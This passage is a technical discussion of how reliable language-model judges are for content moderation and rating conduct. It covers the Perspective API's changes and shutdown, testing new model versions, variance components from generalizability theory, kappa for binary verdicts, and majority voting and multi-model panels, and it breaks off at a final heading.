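Recent models mostly agree on texts that people also find easy. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers coded the same texts separately, without discussing hard cases. Most tasks covered topics such as taxes or fiscal policy, but a few, such as spotting negative campaigning, came closer to judging conduct.

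On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed fairly well, two different models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the researchers were unanimous, and about 27% of the time on texts where the researchers were split. (The paper gives 7.5% and 25%, using a formula that also pairs each model with itself.) The contrast was almost the same on the other seven tasks. The four models sometimes reached different verdicts on the everyday disputes in the previous section, which are probably closer to the texts that split the researchers.

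Experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues asked experts to code the ten texts on which the models disagreed most and the ten on which they agreed most. The experts agreed with one another 60% of the time on the first group and 93% on the second. Agreement between models was 57.1% and 98.6%, respectively, but those figures are less informative because the researchers chose the texts by how much the models agreed.

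A clearer rule can make models more interchangeable. Nakamura and colleagues added definitions and guidance for mixed cases to a task with vague instructions, which raised agreement among the researchers (Krippendorff's alpha) from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions. If an operator moves to a cheaper model, an expanded rule may therefore work less well than a short one.

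### When a service changes or closes

Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, changed substantially under the same name. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore about 99,000 sentence openings from web pages that other researchers had scored with it by September 2020. The number that scored above 0.5, and so counted as toxic, fell from 21,744 (22%) to 11,676 (12%) in February 2023, although the texts were the same. An operator who relies on a language model faces the same risk.

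About 10,000 texts lost the toxic label and only 232 gained it, so the service had clearly become more lenient. The texts' ranking by score may also have changed. After a large general drop in scores, few texts would rise above the cutoff even if the ranking had changed considerably. A fairer check would lower the cutoff for the new scores until both versions flagged the same number of texts, then count the texts they labelled differently.

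Mixing old and new scores can also distort comparisons. HELM, a public ranking of language models, had scored the output of different models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, the results changed for 13 of the 37 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that users could not stay on an older version of the service or consult a log of changes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have advised users to switch to general language models through its AI plugin. Forums that switch can't assume that their old cut scores still apply.

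Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can compare Perspective with possible replacements after it closes. The archive won't show how a replacement would score a particular forum's comments. Operators who want to know have to run a sample of their forum's comments through Perspective before the end of the year.

OpenAI has also replaced its older moderation model, text-moderation, with omni-moderation. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested both on AI-written texts that people had labelled as hateful or not. Both scored 0.838 on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. The new model caught slightly more of the hateful texts (85.4% against 84.8%), but slightly fewer of its flags were correct (82.3% against 84.4%). These overall scores don't show how many individual verdicts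 changed.

The model name in a request also affects whether later runs use the same version. Becker and colleagues requested a dated release of omni-moderation, which should stay the same for as long as OpenAI offers it. Fasching and Lelkes used the name "omni-moderation-latest", which may refer to a different release in future.

### Testing a new version

An operator can prepare for a version change by keeping a fixed set of comments with their verdicts, along with the rule, prompt and model version used for each verdict. A random sample represents ordinary traffic but contains few violations, so the operator should add a separate group of flagged and borderline comments.

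When a new version arrives, the operator should have both versions judge the whole set several times. The old version's stored verdicts aren't enough, because some would also change on a rerun, and the operator needs to know how many.

Suppose the old version flags 50 of 1,000 comments and the new one flags 70.

| | New version flags | New version clears |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 40 | 10 |
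| Old version clears | 30 | 920 |

The new version flags 20 more comments overall. McNemar's test compares the 30 new flags with the 10 lost ones. If the two versions were equally harsh, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the new version is almost certainly harsher.

To look for reordering, the operator raises the new version's cut score until it also flags 50 comments. Suppose the old version flagged 38 of these but not the other 12. If two runs of the old version usually have 45 flags in common, noise explains about five of the 12 mismatches and reordering explains about seven. This assumes that the new version varies about as much between runs as the old one. If the models return only yes or no, the operator can estimate each comment's flag probability from ten runs and use that as its score.

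The harsher version may be applying the rule more accurately, so matching the old flag rate isn't always the right goal. People can check this by reviewing only the 40 comments on which the versions disagreed. The operator should also count the replies with no usable verdict. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, the smaller Gemma model gave no valid label about 15% of the time.

Past sanctions are harder to settle. In the example, the new version would clear 10 of the 50 people whose comments the old one flagged. If the forum does nothing, some of them may stay banned for comments it would now allow. But rerunning every old case would reopen many that the old version might also have decided differently if run again. A reasonable compromise is to recheck only sanctions still in force, and have a person review those that the new version clears on most reruns.

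The forum should show more restraint with the 30 newly flagged comments, since it had already let them stand. It can remove them without penalising their authors. Forums that ban people after a certain number of violations also need to check whether the count mixes verdicts from a milder version and a harsher one. They can do this only if they recorded the version with each verdict. Once the provider has withdrawn the old version, nobody can run it again to settle an appeal.

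## Dividing the variance among runs, prompts and models

Running a model again, rewording its prompt and switching to another model can all change a verdict. Most experiments vary only one of these at a time, so their results don't show which matters most. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for tests of people, measures all three effects on the same scale. It splits the variance in scores into *variance components*, one for real differences between the items and others for the prompt, the model, the run and their combinations. Researchers can then predict how reliable the scores would be with more runs, wordings or models.

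The clearest worked examples with language models use simulated data, AI answers and student essays. The same method applies to judgments of conduct, but the variance components may differ in size.

### Items, facets and the universe

Suppose a forum has a model rate the incivility of its comments from 0 to 5. The comments are the *object of measurement*, the things the scores should distinguish. The prompt wording, the model and the run are *facets*, conditions the forum could vary. It would have equally accepted another wording of the same rule, another capable model or another run. All the combinations it would have accepted form the *universe* it wants to generalize over, and a comment's *universe score* is its average score across them.

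Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats any test as a sample from a universe of possible tests. A score of 4 from one prompt, one model and one run is useful only if most other combinations of prompt, model and run would have given a score close to 4.

To estimate the components, the forum takes a sample of comments and has every model score every comment under every wording, several times each. The comments are then *crossed* with the prompts and models. The runs are *nested* inside each combination, because the third run with one prompt has no special connection to the third run with another. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, writes each score in this design as a sum:

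score = overall mean + item + prompt + model + item×prompt + item×model + prompt×model + item×prompt×model + run

The item term is how far the comment's universe score lies above or below the average. The prompt and model terms are differences in severity. The item×prompt and item×model terms cover differences in how wordings or models rank the comments. The prompt×model term covers wordings that make one model harsher but not another, and the three-way term covers changes in ranking that appear only with a particular pairing of wording and model. The run term contains whatever changes when the same request is run again, plus any other unexplained error.

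The model assumes that the terms are independent, so their variances add up to the total. Which of them count as error depends on how people use the scores. A researcher who only ranks comments can ignore severity because it shifts all the scores together, but that shift can affect which comments a forum removes if it removes everything above a cut score.

Let i, q, m and r stand for items, prompts, models and runs, and let the forum average each comment's score over Q prompts, M models and R runs of each combination. The *relative error* variance, for ranking, is:

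σ²(δ) = σ²(iq)/Q + σ²(im)/M + σ²(iqm)/QM + σ²(r)/QMR

The *absolute error* variance, for scores with a fixed cut, adds the differences in severity:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(q)/Q + σ²(m)/M + σ²(qm)/QM

Each gives a coefficient between 0 and 1. The *generalizability coefficient*, Eρ², applies to rankings, and the *dependability coefficient*, Φ, applies when the level of the score matters:

Eρ² = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(δ))

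Φ = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(Δ))

The number of runs, R, appears in only one term. Extra runs therefore reduce run noise and leave every other component as it was.

### A worked example with simulated scores

Kishore's example uses simulated data. In it, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time, and three models rate how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5. Each model rates every request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, which makes 7,200 scores. Rating whether a request is polite enough comes close to judging conduct. But Kishore chose the variances, generated scores from the equation and rounded them to the scale, so the results illustrate the method without measuring how large the components are in real models.

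| Source | What it means | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Real differences between requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompt | Some wordings are harsher | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model | Some models are harsher | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Item×prompt | Wordings reorder the requests | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Item×model | Models reorder the requests | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt×model | A wording's severity depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
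| Item×prompt×model | Pairings reorder the requests | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run | Reruns differ, plus unexplained error | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was between 0.91 and 0.94 for all 12 combinations of prompt and model, with a median of 0.93. But for a single run of a single combination, Eρ² is 0.74 and Φ is 0.67, so a researcher who checked only reruns would overestimate reliability.

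The rerun alpha is higher because reordering is the same on every run, so its effects are counted as real differences between requests. Adding the three reordering components to the item component gives 1.367, and 1.367/(1.367 + 0.108) is 0.93, the same as the median alpha.

The table also shows that reruns could improve reliability only a little here. Infinitely many runs of one configuration would eliminate run noise, but the three reordering components would still add up to 0.278. Eρ² would be 1.089/(1.089 + 0.278), or about 0.80, and Φ would be about 0.72. The single-run Eρ² of 0.74 is this ceiling of 0.80 multiplied by the rerun reliability of 0.93.

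The difference between scores from two runs of the same configuration has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on the rating scale. When the two scores come from different prompt wordings and different models, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.0 points.

The same equations predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. Statisticians call estimating the components a *G-study* and making these predictions a *D-study* (for "decision"). Except for the row with unlimited runs, these are Kishore's projections:

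| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per request | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 1 × 1 × unlimited | unlimited | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Four calls spread over two wordings and two models improve reliability more than any number of reruns. Using a different wording and a different model for each of the four calls would divide every error component by four and raise Eρ² to 0.92. But this advice depends on the variances Kishore chose. If the model were very noisy and the wording hardly mattered, reruns would be a better use of the calls.

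### Whether the model may change

A facet is *random* if the conditions in the study stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only ones that matter. When a researcher treats the models as fixed, any reordering that those models produce counts as part of what the scores measure rather than as error. In Kishore's design with four prompts and three models, treating the models as fixed raises Eρ² from 0.93 to 0.98 and Φ from 0.90 to 0.96 on the same data.

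The choice matters even more for a single score. These figures all follow from the same simulated components:

| What could have been different | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| The run | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| The run and the wording | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The run, the wording and the model | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Each of the three rows is correct for a different claim. The top row shows how often a forum's present system would give the same judgment again. The middle row suits a forum that will keep its model but might have phrased its rule differently. A researcher who uses a model to report that officers in one district speak less respectfully than those in another needs the bottom row, because the claim is about the officers, not one model's judgments of them.

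Treating the model as fixed is also reasonable only while the model stays the same. If the provider updates it, the forum has drawn a new model from the universe, even if the forum didn't choose to switch.

### Safety verdicts: the average and the single answer

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a similar analysis to real verdicts, though on AI answers rather than human conduct. Four chatbots (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing dropped three answers, leaving 141, and three language models judged whether each was safe. The full design used five wordings and eight runs. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

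Messing wanted to know the overall rate of safe answers, not which answers were safer than others. Differences between items therefore count as error here, since another set of prompts would have given a different rate. The largest sources of variance in the average were:

| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Which judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
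| Item×judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt×judge | 12.4% |
| Run noise | under 0.5% |

Run noise was a large part of the variance in individual verdicts, but it added almost nothing to the variance of their average. In calculating the variance of the average, run variance is divided by the number of verdicts, which is at least 16,920 (141 items × 5 wordings × 3 judges × 8 runs), while the variance between judges is divided only by three, the number of judges.

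When somebody receives a single verdict, the noise isn't reduced by averaging over runs. Messing found that the run variance ranged from 0.001 for answers giving specialized advice to 0.033 for answers about sex crimes. For yes-or-no verdicts scored as 1 and 0, the probability that two runs disagree is twice the run variance, so two runs would disagree on about 0.2% of the specialized advice answers and 6.6% of the answers about sex crimes.

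The same backward calculation applies to the judges. Averaging divides the item×judge variance by both the 141 items and the three judges, but divides the variance in judge severity by the three judges alone. Item×judge still contributes 16.7% after averaging, compared with 43.8% for severity, so in a single verdict it must be about 54 times as large as severity. Disagreement about which answers were unsafe therefore affected a single verdict far more than differences in the judges' severity did, even though severity had the larger effect on the overall rate.

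Margins of error usually account only for the sampling of items, so they shrink as the dataset grows, while the effect of choosing one judge or one prompt wording stays the same. In Messing's data on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large.

Messing treats the judges as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately, but adds the spread between them to the error. This suits researchers who might have chosen another judge, but it makes the intervals too wide for those who care only about this panel. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the right answer 99% to 100% of the time.

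The projections favour varying the conditions over repeating runs, as in Kishore's example. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge, one wording and one run, but would require nine times as many judgements. The full design, with five wordings and eight runs, would require 120 times as many as the baseline and reduce the error by only another 5%.

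A team can find its largest source of variance with a small pilot, without running the full design. Another version of Messing's paper recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs, about 180 requests, which would cost less than a dollar. To estimate how much the choice of judge matters, the team also needs at least a second judge to score some of the items.

### Models that are equally strict but disagree

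Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analyzed scores for 120 texts by thirty college students learning Chinese. Each student wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained examiners and seven models, now old, scored every text from 0 to 6. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, 4.0, 4o and o1, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students were the object of measurement, and the raters and writing tasks were the facets.

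The human examiners were more reliable than the models. When two raters scored two stories and two emails by each student, the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) was 0.81 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. With one rater and one text, the coefficients were much lower and depended heavily on whether the task was treated as fixed.

| One rater, one text | Story, task fixed | Story, task random | Email, task fixed | Email, task random |
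|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Models | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

With the task fixed, the coefficient estimates how closely two raters agree about the same text. By that measure, emails were easier to score than stories. But a student who wrote one good email often wrote a worse one on another topic, so a single email was a weaker measure of the student's ability than a single story. Scoring police officers from traffic stops presents the same problem. Two models could agree perfectly about one stop, and the officer's next stop could still look quite different.

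The models were about equally strict, and differed less in strictness than the two examiners did. For stories, the variance in severity was 0.036 between models and 0.091 between examiners. For emails, it was close to zero between models and 0.096 between examiners. But the models disagreed more than the examiners about particular students on particular tasks. This variance component was 0.311 for the models and 0.068 for the examiners on stories, and 0.396 and 0.088 on emails.

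That component made up about 30% of all the variance in the models' scores. Song and colleagues did no reruns, so run noise can't be separated from lasting disagreements between models. Scoring each essay several times with one model would have helped a lot if most of the component was run noise, but very little if most of it was real disagreement.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a different task. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026), five models (GPT-5.2, Grok, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and ten faculty members estimated how hard exam questions would be. Differences in average severity made up 2.6% of the variance for the models, compared with 16.4% for the faculty. Disagreements about particular questions made up 50.5% for the models and 65.3% for the faculty. These components imply an Eρ² of about 0.48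 for a single model's estimates.

Neither study involved judging conduct or included reruns. Still, together with Messing's data, they suggest that two models can have almost the same average score but disagree about many individual cases.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

The same division works for verdicts without a rating scale. Score a violation as 1 and a clearance as 0, let p be an item's flag probability, and let π be the overall flag rate. The total variance of the verdicts is π(1 − π), which splits into two parts:

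π(1 − π) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

Var(p) is the variance in flag probability from one item to another. The other part is run noise, and it equals half the average pair disagreement. The reliability of a single verdict is the first part as a share of the total:

reliability = Var(p) / [π(1 − π)]

In the 1,000-comment example, π is 0.05, so the total variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Two runs disagreed on 4% of the comments, and the variance from run noise is half that, 0.02. The remaining 0.0275 comes from differences between comments. As a share of the total variance, it is 0.58, the same as Cohen's kappa.

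Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, defined kappa in exactly this way for medical diagnoses. Blackman and Koval (1993), in *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables*, showed that Cohen's kappa and several intraclass correlations become equivalent under Kraemer's model when the sample is large.

Kraemer also interpreted kappa as the average flag probability of items that were flagged once minus that of items that were cleared once. In the example, a flagged comment had a 60% chance of another flag and a cleared comment had a 2.1% chance, a gap of 58 points. The re-flag failure rate, which is the share of flags that would fail to repeat, can therefore be calculated from kappa and the flag rate π alone. It equals (1 − κ)(1 − π), which here is 0.42 × 0.95, or 40%.

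The same calculation works for wordings instead of runs. If a model's reruns always match but two wordings of a rule share only 30 of their 50 flags, the 0.02 comes entirely from the wording.

Reiter and colleagues had models label tweets for offensive language and hate speech, and their results allow a rough version of this calculation for human conduct. The median kappa was 0.91 between reruns and 0.76 between versions of the task, so run noise made up about 9% of the variance in a typical model's labels. The version of the task accounted for at least the 15 points between the two kappas, and probably more, because the second kappa compared majority labels, which contain less run noise. For a single model, arbitrary choices about the prompt seem to have mattered at least one and a half times as much as the run. These figures are approximate because they combine medians across different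 models.

### Scores with a cut

Many systems ask for a score and then convert it into a verdict, which loses reliability. Kraemer calculated that if scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.70, the yes-or-no verdicts based on them have a kappa of at most 0.49, reached when the cutoff splits the items in half. By the same formula, the rerun reliability of 0.93 in Kishore's example would become a kappa of at most about 0.76, and the Φ of 0.67 would become at most about 0.47.

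How much this matters for one person depends on how close the score is to the cut. Suppose a request's universe score is 0.3 points above the cut in Kishore's simulated data, and the errors follow a bell curve. If run noise were the only error, the request would score below the cut 18% of the time. If the choice of wording and model also added error, it would score below the cut 34% of the time.

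Statisticians have a version of Φ for this situation. It takes account of the distance between the cut, λ, and the average score, μ:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(i) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(i) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Φ(λ) rises as the cut moves away from the average, because fewer items are then close to the cut. A value of 0.9 does not mean that a decision has a 90% chance of being correct, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers, written for the experiment, against lists of ten points. With a pass mark of six points, the model made the right decision 90% of the time, but Φ(λ) was 0.52. When Zhu replaced the model's verdicts with correct ones, Φ(λ) was still only 0.54.

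Zhu's index treated the checklist points as the facet, not the runs or wordings. Different answers might have passed under a different checklist, and Φ(λ) counts that as error even if the judge never makes a mistake. Researchers who report a reliability coefficient for a judge should therefore state which facets they varied. If they varied neither the judge nor its prompt, the coefficient may depend mostly on the test.

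### Few models, loose paraphrases and bunched scores

Estimates of how much models differ are often very imprecise, because studies rarely include more than a few models. In Kishore's example, the variance in severity between models was 0.077, but with only three models the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. If the true value were at the top of that range and everything else stayed the same, Φ for a single score would be 0.19 instead of 0.67. The estimate for reordering was more precise, with an interval of 0.126 to 0.191, because each of the 120 requests provides some evidence about it.

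How the variance divides also depends on which models a study includes. Another version of Messing's paper compared different sets of three safety judges. Item×judge accounted for 23.8% of the total variance with the original set, which mixed stronger and weaker models, and 28.3% with three open models. Using only the strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, didn't bring the verdicts closer together, and item×judge accounted for 60.6%.

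The models in a study aren't a random sample from any population. Many were trained on overlapping data, so three of them may agree more than three independent judges would. Treating models as fixed effects avoids assuming that they represent all capable models, but it limits the conclusions to the models in the study.

Adding prompt wordings is relatively easy, and Kishore recommends six to ten, but it is hard to decide which ones are equivalent. A paraphrase that adds a criterion or softens "clearly violates" to "may violate" changes the rule, so the resulting differences in verdicts are not measurement error. Nearly identical paraphrases make the verdicts look too stable. Messing had Claude Opus 4.6 write alternative versions of one instruction, and describes the resulting estimate of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. Kishore suggests settling the rubric first, then varying only features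 such as the order of the descriptions or the output format, and having two experts confirm that the versions mean the same thing.

All these coefficients, like the intraclass correlation, also fall when the items are alike and their scores bunch together. In a simulation by Zhu, the reliability of a judge with a constant error rate of 4.7% ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how varied the answers were.

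*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in judgments of human conduct. DeepSeek-V3 and faculty members scored how well 92 medical students questioned and communicated with a simulated patient. Nearly all the students did well, with median scores of 93 and 94 out of 100. The model's and faculty's scores differed by only 3.1 points on average, but the intraclass correlation was 0.51. Correcting for the narrow range raised it to about 0.72. For communication alone, where the faculty's scores were even more tightly bunched, the correlation was 0.29. The same effect is likely on a forum where almost every comment is civil, so it would be better to report the error in points or the pair disagreement alongside any coefficient.

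When violations are rare, the shares of variance also depend on the method of calculation. Messing's main analysis treats "safe" and "unsafe" as ordinary numbers, 1 and 0. In another version of the paper, using a model designed for yes-or-no data raised the item×judge share from 44% to 87%. The ranking of the components stayed broadly the same, so such results are more useful for choosing what to vary next than for quoting exact percentages.

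Even a precise estimate can count a shared mistake as a real difference between items. Kishore built such a mistake into the simulation by making all three models favour longer requests. For each standard deviation of length (about ten words), the models' scores rose 0.23 points more than the simulated human raters' scores. This bias increased the variance between items, which made the scores look more reliable.

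Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found signs of the same problem with real judgments of people at work. Sixteen models read transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and rated the teaching on seven aspects. Their ratings agreed more with one another than with those of trained observers. The observers watched videos while the models had only text, which may partly explain that gap. But the models also did poorly at predicting which classes went on to learn more. Hardy and Kim used generalizability theory to divide up the error in those predictions, and found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of it.

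## What repeating and pooling verdicts can repair

The simplest remedy for a noisy judge is to run it several times and act on the majority verdict. Voting makes each decision more likely to match the model's usual verdict. Outcomes are then steadier, but accuracy improves only where the usual verdict is right.

### How fast a majority settles

Suppose a comment has a flag probability p above 0.5, so the model's usual verdict is "violation". A forum runs the model K times, where K is odd, and follows the majority. If the runs are independent, the chance that the majority matches the usual verdict is a binomial sum:

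P(K) = Σ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, for j from (K + 1)/2 to K

C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick which j runs flag the comment. With five runs at p = 0.7, the majority verdict is "violation" if three (30.9%), four (36.0%) or all five (16.8%) runs return it, for a total probability of 83.7%.

| p | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | 21 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 84% |
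| 0.7 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 97.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Near-even cases need many runs before a majority vote becomes reliable. If a single run returns the more common verdict with probability p = 0.55, a forum would need about 270 runs for the majority to match that verdict 95% of the time. Even at p = 0.7, two people who post the same words have a 42% chance of getting different outcomes from single runs, 27% with five votes each, and 14% with eleven.

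If a coin toss settles ties, adding one run to an odd number of runs does not make the majority verdict more accurate. Liu (2026) proves this for a fourth vote added to three in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*.

### Averaging scores

For numerical scores, the equivalent of voting is to take the mean. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, set out the reasoning behind the standard formula, which Spearman and Brown published separately in 1910. Averaging K runs divides the noise variance by K and leaves the real differences between items alone. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has reliability:

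ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

By the formula, a single-run reliability of 0.58 rises to 0.73 when two runs are averaged, 0.87 with five and 0.94 with eleven. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), Claude Fable 5 rated each of 18 simulated counselling sessions between AI systems three times. On its least stable scale, reliability was 0.46 for one run and 0.72 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. This example illustrates the formula but doesn't test it, because both figures come from the same three runs.

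The Spearman–Brown formula applies to the average of repeated verdicts, and a forum that turns that average into a yes-or-no verdict may gain much less reliability. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, single verdicts had a reliability of 0.58 and 40% of flags failed to repeat. Two different mixes of comments fit those figures. If 83 comments each had a 60% chance of being flagged and the rest had none, a majority vote of five would reduce the failure rate only to 32%. If 30 comments were certain to be flagged and the other 970 each had a 2% chance, the same vote would reduce it to under 1%. The formula gives a reliability of about 0.87 in both cases.

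### Eleven runs, on average

Yagubyan, whose two small OpenAI models had an average minority share of 13.6%, also measured how many runs it takes to reproduce the majority verdict of 50. Each model compared pairs of AI answers, chosen to be close in quality, on 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at a temperature of 1. A single run matched the majority verdict in 86.6% of cases, a majority vote of three runs in about 90%, and a majority vote of eleven in 95%.

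Three runs were enough to reach 95% on the 14 steadier tasks, but the other 15 tasks took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 were too few for 95%. Applying the binomial formula to Yagubyan's published rates for each task gives a match of about 94% with eleven runs, close to the reported figure. By the same calculation, roughly nine tenths of the remaining mismatches come from 11 of the 58 combinations of model and task, those in which at least 36% of runs gave the minority verdict. Paying for eleven runs on every item therefore spends most of the money on items that didn't need them, and still leaves the hardest ones unsettled.

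Setting the temperature to zero cut the minority share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts still varied between runs on seven of the 29 tasks. Voting gave little protection against a change of wording. On ten tasks, Yagubyan compared the usual instructions with a version that also asked the model to think step by step. The majority verdict across 20 runs changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be noise, since 20 runs are too few to reliably identify the majority in a near-even case.

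Twenty-nine tasks and two models from one provider are weak evidence for a general rule. Because the order of the answers varied between runs, voting also averaged out any preference the models had for the first answer. Most comments on an ordinary forum are probably easier to judge than these close pairs, and one run would be enough for them.

### Errors that every run shares

If a model gives the correct verdict on a comment in only 40% of runs, a majority vote over five runs is correct 32% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven runs is correct 25% of the time. As the number of votes grows, accuracy across all items approaches the share of items on which the model is right in more than half of runs.

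Liu also derives a limit that an operator can calculate without knowing the correct answers. Taking the majority vote of three runs can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two runs disagree. For the 1,000 comments, where two runs disagree 4% of the time, the limit is two percentage points.

Liu tested small models on two language tasks, including spotting duplicate questions, but not on judgments of conduct. At a temperature of 0.2, two runs of Qwen2.5 7B disagreed on about 0.6% of items in one task, so voting could change very few answers. Voting over five runs raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 2.6 points at a temperature of 2, but did not raise it at 0.2. The higher temperature had also made the model's single answers less accurate, so some of the gain only offset that loss.

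An operator with a labelled sample can predict the benefit of majority voting by running the judge twice on each item. According to Liu's proof, a majority vote of three runs is certain to be more accurate on average than a single run if pairs with exactly one correct verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones.

More verdicts don't fix a consistent bias in an overall comparison either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) looked at 23 pairs of AI systems where human voters had a clear favourite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human choice on 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts. At every sample size tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to match it on 6 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 on 8 and GPT-6 Luna on 16. A majority vote of the five models failed on 3 pairs, which was better than those three models but worse than Haiku and Flash-Lite.

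### Different models for the same number of calls

A forum could run five models once each instead of running one model five times. This also averages out lasting differences between the models, as in Kishore's simulation. A real panel gains more if its members make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey sampling. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, k judges are worth

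k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Reruns of the Qwen3 models in the earlier study by Yang and colleagues had error correlations of at least 0.94, so by this formula five of them are worth barely more than one vote. Kohli's nine models, from seven families, had a correlation of 0.39 when they judged how two sentences relate, so any five of them would be worth about two votes.

| Panel | Votes cast | φ | Effective votes |
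|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last two rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models compared AI answers. The small models added independent votes because their mistakes differed from those of the leading models, but they also made more mistakes. On the same 400 comparisons, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a set of 300 comparisons about safety, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

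So a panel is worth having when its members are about equally good and make mistakes on different items. When one member is clearly better, the others can outvote it. In Kohli's tests, the panel of nine was right 77.7% of the time on one set of sentences, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time. But an operator can't know which model is best without a labelled sample, and using a panel at least avoids the risk of picking the worst.

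Studies disagree about whether models from different companies make more varied mistakes than models from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and concluded that a new prompt adds less than a model from a new family. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none among leading models.

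If only an average matters, a forum can get much of the benefit of a panel with one call per comment. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges to items in rotation, so that harsh and lenient judges cancel out in the overall score. The researchers ranked five AI models using five calls per test question. When one judge made all the calls, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated samples, compared with 20% under rotation. Rotation would suit a researcher tracking a forum's civility over time, but it would be a poor way to enforce rules, because each user's verdict would depend on which model came next.

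### Treating a split vote as a warning

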